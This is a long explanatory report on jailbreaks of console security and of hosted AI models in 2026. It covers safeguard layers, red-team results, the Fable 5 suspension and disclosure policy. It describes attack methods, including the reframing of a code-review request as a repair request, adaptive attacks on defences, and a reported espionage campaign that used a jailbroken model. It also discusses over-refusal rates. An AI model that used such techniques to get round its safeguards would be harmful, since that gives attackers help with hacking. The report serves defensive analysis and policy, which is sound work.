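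Hobbyist access probably helps by removing one motive to break a console's security from a small group of very capable people, which can matter a lot when everyone else depends on their work. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* reports that after the group released its PlayStation 3 exploits, almost all the people who used them were interested in piracy. For the PlayStation 4, the group withheld its exploits and published its work on Linux instead, expecting others to find their own exploits.

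Microsoft seems to be going further. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) reports that its new Xbox Labs division is embracing AI-assisted modification of games and consoles, although it is too early to know what owners will be allowed to do.

### Banning the consoles that makers cannot fix

When a maker cannot patch a flaw, it can still punish people for using it by banning their consoles from its online service. Each console identifies itself when it connects to the maker's servers, so the maker can look for signs of modification and refuse the connection from then on, even though the owner controls the console itself.

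In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s from its online service. Press estimates ranged from 600,000 to a million consoles, equivalent to roughly 3–5% of the service's 20 million members. The banned consoles could still play copied games offline, so the ban mattered mainly to people who wanted to play against others online. Pirates responded with disc-drive software designed to avoid detection.

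Fortune (2025) reported that Nintendo's new terms let it remotely disable consoles used for piracy. Kasiya (2026), in *Can Microsoft Brick Your Xbox Series X?*, found that Microsoft warns in its licence that circumvention may make an Xbox permanently unusable. These threats make piracy financially riskier. A Switch 2 cost $450 at launch, so a pirate who loses one has to avoid paying for about six $80 games to break even.

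Bans can also affect people who haven't pirated anything. Someone who buys a used console may not discover that it is banned until they try to go online. In 2025, some Switch 2 owners reported bans after playing second-hand game cards that a previous owner had apparently copied. People who only want to run homebrew risk the same penalty as pirates.

### The PlayStation 5 and Switch 2 in late 2026

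Hackers had been releasing limited jailbreaks for the PlayStation 5 since 2022, but a broader one became possible in 2026, partly because of a dispute over a reward. A hacker called Jordy found two memory bugs and reported them through HackerOne, a platform that handles rewards for reporting security flaws. According to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026), HackerOne replied that someone else had already reported the bugs, so Jordy would not be paid. Jordy then announced a public release. The bugs affected system software up to version 13.60.

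Harper (2026) reported in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* that a new PlayStation 5 jailbreak was available for many versions by 29 September, and warned anyone who wanted to play *Grand Theft Auto VI* to think twice. Within days, jailbroken PlayStation 5s could run games made for the first Xbox, according to TweakTown's *A jailbroken PS5 can now run original Xbox games* (2026).

The Switch 2 resisted hacking for longer than early headlines suggested. One hacker ran a small piece of unapproved code the day after the console's launch in June 2025, but it only drew a pattern on the screen. In May 2026, developers quoted in *Nintendo Switch 2 Hack Still Years Away* (Sabi, 2026) still thought that a meaningful break could take years.

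Sammy Hajhamid published a Switch 2 jailbreak five months later. Hajhamid (2026), in *jailbreaking the switch 2*, describes about two weeks of substantial work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could control the console and restart it after crashes. Codex needed Hajhamid's help. It got into the console's browser through a publicly known flaw, but the Switch 2's newer protections limited what it could do from there. Hajhamid then turned to software made for the first Switch, which was less likely to have those protections. AI probably made the work much faster, but we can't tell how much from one success by a skilled hacker.

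The result was also modest. The jailbreak disappears whenever the console loses power, and *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* (Parreno, 2026) notes that it cannot run copied games. Nintendo appears to have removed the program the jailbreak relied on from its shop within about a day. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that an update closed the hole in the operating system on 10 November, 19 days after Hajhamid announced the jailbreak. Hackers can still take control of certain games on an updated Switch 2, but they can no longer use them to reach the rest of the console.

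## Jailbreaks of hosted chatbots

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a provider's computers, and people use it over the internet, so someone who wants to jailbreak it has no copy to practise on. Every attempt reaches the company's servers, where the company can see it. By contrast, Markus Gaasedelen could restart an Xbox One as often as the attack required without Microsoft knowing.

### The layers of defence

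OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models released that July, describes these defences in detail. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down forbidden requests, including ones disguised by known kinds of jailbreak. If a chatbot has no other protection, an attacker only has to find wording that the training did not prepare it for.

Classifiers add a second barrier. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on every conversation to see whether it touches on dangerous areas of biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower AI model checks the answer and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category. On the two larger models, further classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes. When the activity looks like the start of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text and runs a separate check to determine whether to continue. OpenAI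 trains the refusals and the classifiers separately, so that one input is less likely to defeat both. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk hacking cases.

A third layer covers accounts. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and OpenAI can then tighten an account's limits, suspend it or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can send OpenAI an identifier for each of their customers, which lets it act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

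Bans matter because most jailbreaks take many attempts to develop. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of success, and each failure has a chance b of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

s / (s + (1 − s) × b)

If s is 1% and nobody is ever banned, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. If one failure in ten leads to a ban, the chance falls to about 9%. These numbers are illustrative. A banned attacker can open another account, but identity checks, the fourth layer, make that harder. OpenAI also uses identity checks to give vetted biologists and security workers abilities that it withholds from everyone else.

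The last layer is rapid patching. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and retests them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the flagship model the company released that September, mentions a response team that works around the clock.

Film studios could not see who was attacking a disc or close that person's account, and when they changed the keys, this protected only later discs. Denuvo can monitor legitimate activations, but a cracked game runs without its authorization. Console makers can issue bans and patches, although an owner can avoid a patch by staying offline. A chatbot's users cannot avoid a patch, because the only copy of the model is on the company's computers.

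Unlike a decrypted film, which is just as useful after a million people have copied it, a jailbreak also has to keep working on the developer's servers, and the developer is likely to notice it sooner if more people use it. But a patch can't take back an answer that has already reached the user, just as it can't take back copies of the film.

### From copied prompts to hours of expert work

Early chatbots relied mostly on refusal training. Soon after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, users were sharing ready-made jailbreaks that anyone could copy and use. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes one that worked on almost any forbidden request, from hacking to biological weapons. Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online in 2022 and 2023. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time against OpenAI's leading models,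 and the oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days.

By 2025 the best-defended models were much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the Institute had still found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. According to the report, the roughly 40-fold rise that Xander Davies had described in the time experts needed to find a jailbreak, from ten minutes to over seven hours, came from two tests concerning biological misuse. The second model required a new technique, and the Institute expected a novice to need far longer.

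In January 2026 Anthropic reported a stronger result for its newest classifier system. According to CNAS, testers spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. The following month, the Institute published an automated attack that could jailbreak well-defended models without access to their internals.

CNAS thinks this attack began a new era of easier jailbreaks, citing two later breaks. OpenAI reports that in April the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks. In June the Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long tasks within days. But CNAS does not show that the Institute used the new attack either time,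 and six hours is close to the seven it had needed in 2025. The evidence fits a continuing contest between attackers and defenders at least as well as a sudden advantage for attackers.

In July the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the Institute expected to find more like them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a better result for September. Four private companies specialising in red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system) found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and added protections against them before release. The card's red-teaming section includes no result from the Institute, so it is unclear whether Astra has passed the test that earlier models failed.

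| Date | System | Testers and subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | ChatGPT | The public, almost any subject | Copied prompts worked for months |
| 2024–2025 | Unnamed model | The Institute, biology | 10 minutes |
| Six months later | Unnamed model | The Institute, biology | Over 7 hours |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's new classifiers | Anthropic's testers, mainly weapons of mass destruction | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours |
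| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Institute, hacking | 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | The Institute | Hours for single exchanges, days for long tasks |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | The Institute, hacking | Broken in every round, often within hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Four private companies, mainly hacking | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

The time needed to break a model did rise from minutes to hours, but it did not keep rising at the same rate. Another 40-fold increase would have raised it from seven hours to about 280, or seven working weeks, but the Institute was still breaking models within hours in mid-2026. Safeguards may be harder to build for hacking than for biology. Davies also said that each time defenders improved, his team developed more sophisticated attacks.

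Most of these breaks happened in arranged tests, often before release, so time to first break is a poor measure for hosted models. The first known defeat of GPT-5.6's safeguards came before the public could use the model, and OpenAI had the chance to respond.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Testers define jailbreaks differently. UK AISI looks for attacks that work across many requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak allowed, then how much hacking skill the model kept while jailbroken. A tester could have obtained some forbidden answers from Astra without the result counting as a serious jailbreak.

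The second test is useful because a jailbreak can damage the model's work. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on an older type of AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak did little or no damage to its skill. With the other layers of safeguards on, the jailbroken model's success rate fell to 10.0%, and after further changes it was zero, though that result applies only to this attack.

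The Institute's testers also have help that outsiders lack. For GPT-5.6, they could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and immediate feedback from its classifiers. In earlier work on biology, OpenAI gave them models with some protections removed and turned off parts of its enforcement. An outsider would have less information and might lose accounts, so what took the Institute six hours could take someone else weeks.

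Expert hours can also understate the effort behind an attack, because they leave out computing time and the years the Institute's team has spent learning to do this. The 1,700 hours in Anthropic's test came from many people with different levels of skill, so dividing 1,700 by six is not a reliable measure of how much stronger Anthropic's system was than GPT-5.5's. But a public release exposes a model to far more people than any test does, and they can keep trying for months.

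Finally, it matters how much the attacker wants the model to do. One answer may be enough to reveal a dangerous fact. A serious cyberattack, according to OpenAI, takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and if each needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's costs would rise exponentially. This is true only if a block ends the whole task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each one. The chance of completing all 100 without a block is

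0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 38,000. But if the attacker can simply retry a blocked step, the task takes an average of 100 / 0.9, or about 111 attempts, which is hardly more than 100. A long task is therefore much safer when a block also puts the account at risk. A universal jailbreak that works for the whole task removes even this protection, and the Institute found such jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

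### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence can do well in a test because the attacks were not designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take over a model that reads it. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most.

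This is strong evidence against trusting a defence that its inventors have tested only on a fixed list of old attacks. It is weaker evidence about a commercial chatbot as a whole, because no company was banning accounts or patching jailbreaks during the study. Vassilev's proof is also a reason to judge filters by how much effort an adaptive attacker needs to get past them.

The same caution applies to the very large improvements OpenAI reports for Astra. The table gives results for the models alone, without classifiers or bans.

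| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreaks on the most dangerous biology | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Refused jailbreaks on hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Handled the most dangerous biology requests safely in a broader test | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Did not wrongly refuse harmless biology requests | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The first two rows come from a fixed set of jailbreaks that OpenAI had AI attackers write to defeat earlier models, so the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 partly reflect OpenAI's choice of test. Attacks designed for an old model are also easier for a new one to resist. OpenAI reduced this problem by taking half of the jailbreaks from an attacker that it had not used in training. It also ran a separate test in which attackers could change their approach after each reply, and Astra again did better than earlier models. The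 improvement is probably real, but it is uncertain how large it would be against a determined person.

Even Astra, which refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, lets 8.5% through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since the same idea may fail every time or work every time. The calculation still shows why a company would want other layers of defense behind a model that refuses more than nine jailbreaks in ten.

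One layer of safeguards can also hide another's failure. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biological-risk organisation SecureBio, describes tests of the model that OpenAI released in November. With the biology classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading the checks meant to stop dangerous purchases of biological material. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those versions would not have revealed the problem.

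### Strong protection for a few subjects

The times in the series are for the strongest parts of a few companies' defences. Defences on other subjects can be far easier to break. Davies also found that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. UK AISI adds that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

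More capable models were not much safer by default. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much money and work each developer put into its defences, including which models it chose to protect most heavily.

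Models from the same company can differ widely in how often they refuse jailbreaks. In September OpenAI also released Sol and Luna, cheaper relatives of Astra. They refused 81.3% and 73.0%, respectively, of the jailbreaks about the most dangerous biology, compared with 98.2% for Astra. OpenAI considered Sol and Luna less dangerous at hacking than Astra and gave them the less extensive safeguards it had used in July. This makes sense if an attacker gains less from breaking a weaker model, but the highest score in a model family should not be taken as representative of the other models.

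Biology safeguards are easier to defend than hacking safeguards, partly because fewer people need the forbidden information. A classifier can block advice on making a pathogen more dangerous without inconveniencing most users. Hacking is harder to separate from legitimate work, because a security engineer may need to build an attack to check that a flaw is real before fixing it.

The stakes have risen as defences have improved. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both models broke into it with their cyber safeguards turned off. The test didn't measure how hard those safeguards are to bypass, but it suggests that a jailbreak of a 2026 model could be much more useful to an attacker than the copied prompts of 2022.

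### The cost in false refusals

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. It judged that delaying the whole model for weeks or months to build a more precise classifier would be worse.

Blocked questions went to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users usually still got an answer. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People can now get Fable 5's help with things like lab results, symptoms and coursework. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

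Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying parts of a snake venom that can make blood pressure collapse. A classifier that sees only a request about the venom may be unable to tell a drug researcher from a poisoner, however well Anthropic trains it.

OpenAI's models show a similar trade-off. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share missed fell by about half. Over the same period, wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7% of harmless requests, according to OpenAI.

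When forbidden use is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct blocks, as with China's firewall. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests Astra would correctly refuse about 83 and wrongly refuse about 4,700. It would probably make fewer wrong refusals in real use, because test writers tend to choose harmless questions that look suspicious.

However, better training can both make a model safer and reduce false refusals, at least until the only requests it still gets wrong are ones that even an expert would find ambiguous. In the earlier table, GPT-6 Astra handled dangerous biology requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and also refused fewer harmless ones.

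Safeguards have hindered legitimate security workers more than most users. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved building an attack to prove that a flaw was real. It completed 92% for people in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Identity checks can therefore prevent much of the disruption to legitimate work, but only for people admitted to such programmes. OpenAI initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers, and it expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work unrelated to security.

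### The cost in computing

Running a classifier also takes computing power. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that an early version of Anthropic's system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. For the version tested in January 2026, Anthropic reported about 1% extra computing and a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

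Much of the saving came from checking in two stages, as OpenAI now does. If a quick check costs c₁ per request, a thorough one costs c₂, and the quick check flags a fraction f of requests, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose the quick check uses 1% as much compute as the main model, the thorough check uses 50%, and 2% of requests need the thorough check. Together, the checks use 2% as much compute as the main model, compared with 50% if every request went through the thorough check. The saving depends on the quick check catching harmful requests, because any it misses never reach the thorough check.

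Looking for jailbreaks before release costs money too. The 700,000 chip-hours OpenAI used on GPT-5.6 would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, which is a lot for an academic team but very little for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI's count of 200,000 hours for Astra covers only one part of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, so the lower total does not show that OpenAI tried less hard on Astra.

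### What is known about real misuse

Most evidence of real misuse comes from the AI companies themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group jailbroke Claude and used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Some security researchers criticised the report for leaving out the technical details others would need to check it.

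Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it, banning accounts as it found them. By Schwartau's formula, detection and response together took too long to protect some of the victims. But the response cut the group off from the model it was using. A company can't do the same to someone who has a cracked game or a downloaded model.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also tested it on ordinary conversations. With users' permission, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used an automatic system to look for forbidden content. OpenAI estimated that about 9 replies in 100,000 would break its rules on harassment and about 70 in 100,000 its rules on sexual content. These figures include accidental lapses as well as successful jailbreaks, and the automatic labels are less reliable for rare problems. Forbidden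 replies therefore seem rare in everyday use, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would still produce many of them.

Such low rates are little reassurance about biological weapons, where one capable person might be enough to carry out an attack. There seems to be no public case of a biological attack that a chatbot jailbreak made possible. But that record is short, since UK AISI first saw models write workable instructions for its test experiments in late 2024. Someone who used such help in secret might also go unnoticed for years.

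## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Three days later the US government issued an order in response to a jailbreak of Fable 5, which led Anthropic to switch off both versions.

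According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times, and officials had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take it down and did not explain the threat.

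The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. CNAS notes that the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

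On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, after almost three weeks offline.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the technique as a simple change in what the researchers asked for. Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but repaired the same code when asked, which required finding the flaws first. The researchers used some code with publicly known flaws and some in which they had planted new ones. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

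Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes, since programmers often test a repair by attacking the flaw to see whether the attack still works.

### A dangerous break or routine defensive work?

The government saw a danger in Mythos, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute then used to test hacking, and that it could find several flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. An official told Axios that no other model had reached that level. Only Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept this ability from the public, and what the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a way past them. A source familiar with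 the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so it evidently did not count the one that the UK Institute had extended to long tasks. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in the Amazon report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the one exploit could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

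These tests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced, because the researchers had used known or planted flaws. A better test would have compared how many difficult, undiscovered flaws the jailbroken Fable 5 and the weaker models could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view accurately, it weakens the government's case.

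About 100 outside security professionals took Anthropic's side in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. The letter argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris, who also signed it, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read the Amazon report, so they could judge how useful the models were to defenders but not how serious this jailbreak was.

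Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) were more worried about jailbreaks of this kind. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they argue that even a limited jailbreak is dangerous if it targets a high-risk subject. CNAS considered the severity unresolved and blamed the crisis on the lack of a standing process. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and choose a response proportionate to the risk, from a patch to cutting off public access. Under that process, the government would have compared the models itself before deciding whether to restrict one.

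Politics may also have influenced the decision. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic had worsened tensions by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat".

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for hacking jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft that Anthropic published in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), scores a jailbreak on four axes:

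| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
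| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The sum of the scores determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were four times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one. Assessors cannot lower the level, but they can raise it if they think the sum understates the risk, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix.

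Capability gain, the first axis, matters most because a score of zero there makes the rating CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic's test results put the Amazon technique at CJS-0, even though it was simple and quickly became public. If the government was right that the technique gave access to abilities no other tool had, being simple and public would make it more serious. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about capability gain.

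In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that was serious in 2021 scores zero today. The difference comes entirely from this axis, because the model's output is the same both times. Assessors could have raised the jailbreak's level in 2021 even if it had found nothing else and so scored zero for breadth, because a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software is serious enough by itself.

### Measuring a break against what attackers already have

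Suppose a jailbroken model can find 50 flaws in a program and public tools can find 10 of them. The jailbreak lets an attacker find 40 more flaws than public tools would. If public tools improve until they can find 45 of the 50, the same jailbreak adds only five. The safeguard's failure then matters much less, even though nobody has repaired it.

A model's hacking safeguards therefore provide less protection over time as other tools catch up. Moussouris expected in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. The most capable models have also advanced since then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, without their safeguards, broke into the hardest simulated company network the UK Institute had built. Ordinary attackers would still have to get past those safeguards.

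A jailbreak can score zero even when attackers can do serious damage with other tools, so a low score does not mean that people are safe. Comparing a jailbreak with other available tools can also excuse weak safeguards across the industry. If two models are equally capable and equally easy to jailbreak, each developer can argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing because attackers can use the other model. Fixing only one would achieve little, but fixing both would make attackers worse off. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that two leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each cost under $300 to break, whereas Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up under the same conditions.

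Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises another problem, which is that none of the four axes in Anthropic's scale accounts for where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can control a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic modelled its scale on CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and also ignores where the flawed software is running. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, partly because they don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

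### What the new classifier cost defenders

Anthropic had never intended to block all searches for software flaws. Its rules treat a search as low-risk if other tools can find the flaw, and as high-risk if no other widely available model can. The boundary between permitted and forbidden requests therefore also shifts as other tools and models improve. A classifier can hardly predict how hard a flaw will be to find before the model has found it, which may help explain why Anthropic also blocks a large share of low-risk requests.

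When the classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5's return blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the change had increased false alarms but did not give a figure in its announcement.

In June Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's figure of over 99% of cases blocked is evidence against the first prediction if it holds up outside the company's own tests, but the extra false alarms support the second. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers can use foreign or open-weight models. Research on safeguards can also trigger the classifier. Resilient Cyber's writer was using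 Fable 5 to search for recent jailbreak papers when the system switched to Opus 4.8.

### Reporting jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies whose models it affects. But the programme pays nothing, which can lead researchers to release their findings publicly instead. After HackerOne refused a reward for PlayStation 5 bugs, Jordy announced that they would be made public.

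People who find jailbreaks that elicit help with biological or chemical weapons have fewer options for reporting them. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for such reports, but only from researchers they have accepted, who must sign agreements that restrict what they can say even after the jailbreak is fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

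AI companies mostly grade jailbreak reports themselves, and they have a reason to play down the severity because a serious jailbreak embarrasses them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company at once and allow publication after a fixed period. Software security has had a similar body since 1988.

Public claims about jailbreaks are hard to assess without independent grading. 0DIN, a company that catalogues jailbreaks, says that 11 techniques it already had on file worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release, but that number means little unless we know what each one unlocked. In July Pliny the Liberator claimed to have an unpublished technique that works on all leading models. The CJS scale would not be enough to judge how serious this is, because it scores breadth by the number of hacking tasks a technique works on,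 not the number of models. Outsiders would also need to see what the jailbroken models could do.

The government has not published its own standard. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but did not release it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how serious a jailbreak must be to prompt another order like the one in June.

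The industry moved closer to a public standard in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. Resilient Cyber had warned in response to Anthropic's draft that a scale run by the companies it rates would lack credibility, and the same objection applies to one run by their industry group. Resilient Cyber preferred an existing standards body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation, although the writer of the response helped found OWASP's project for scoring flaws in AI systems.

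## Proofs that filters on AI models must have holes

Testers have jailbroken nearly every AI model they have seriously attacked, but that record can't show whether the next model can be jailbroken too. Several groups of researchers have tried to settle the question with proofs like Vassilev's. Their theorems mainly support the claim that some way past the safeguard always exists. A few also address how hard it is to find one. None of the theorems models a company that monitors its users and closes accounts.

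### Rules that no program can check

Suppose a developer wants a filter that blocks every program that would do damage when run. An attacker can write a program that carries out a long calculation and does damage only if the calculation finishes. To judge that program correctly, the filter has to work out whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to nearly every question about what a program does. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) applied the theorem to AI models that read or write code.

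In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assume a model that can produce any finite text. They prove that a perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, exists if and only if some program can decide which texts break the rule. The developer could use such a program as the filter, and a perfect filter would itself be such a program, because it gives the right verdict on every text. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents that run code, and adds that no finite list of banned programs can include every dangerous one.

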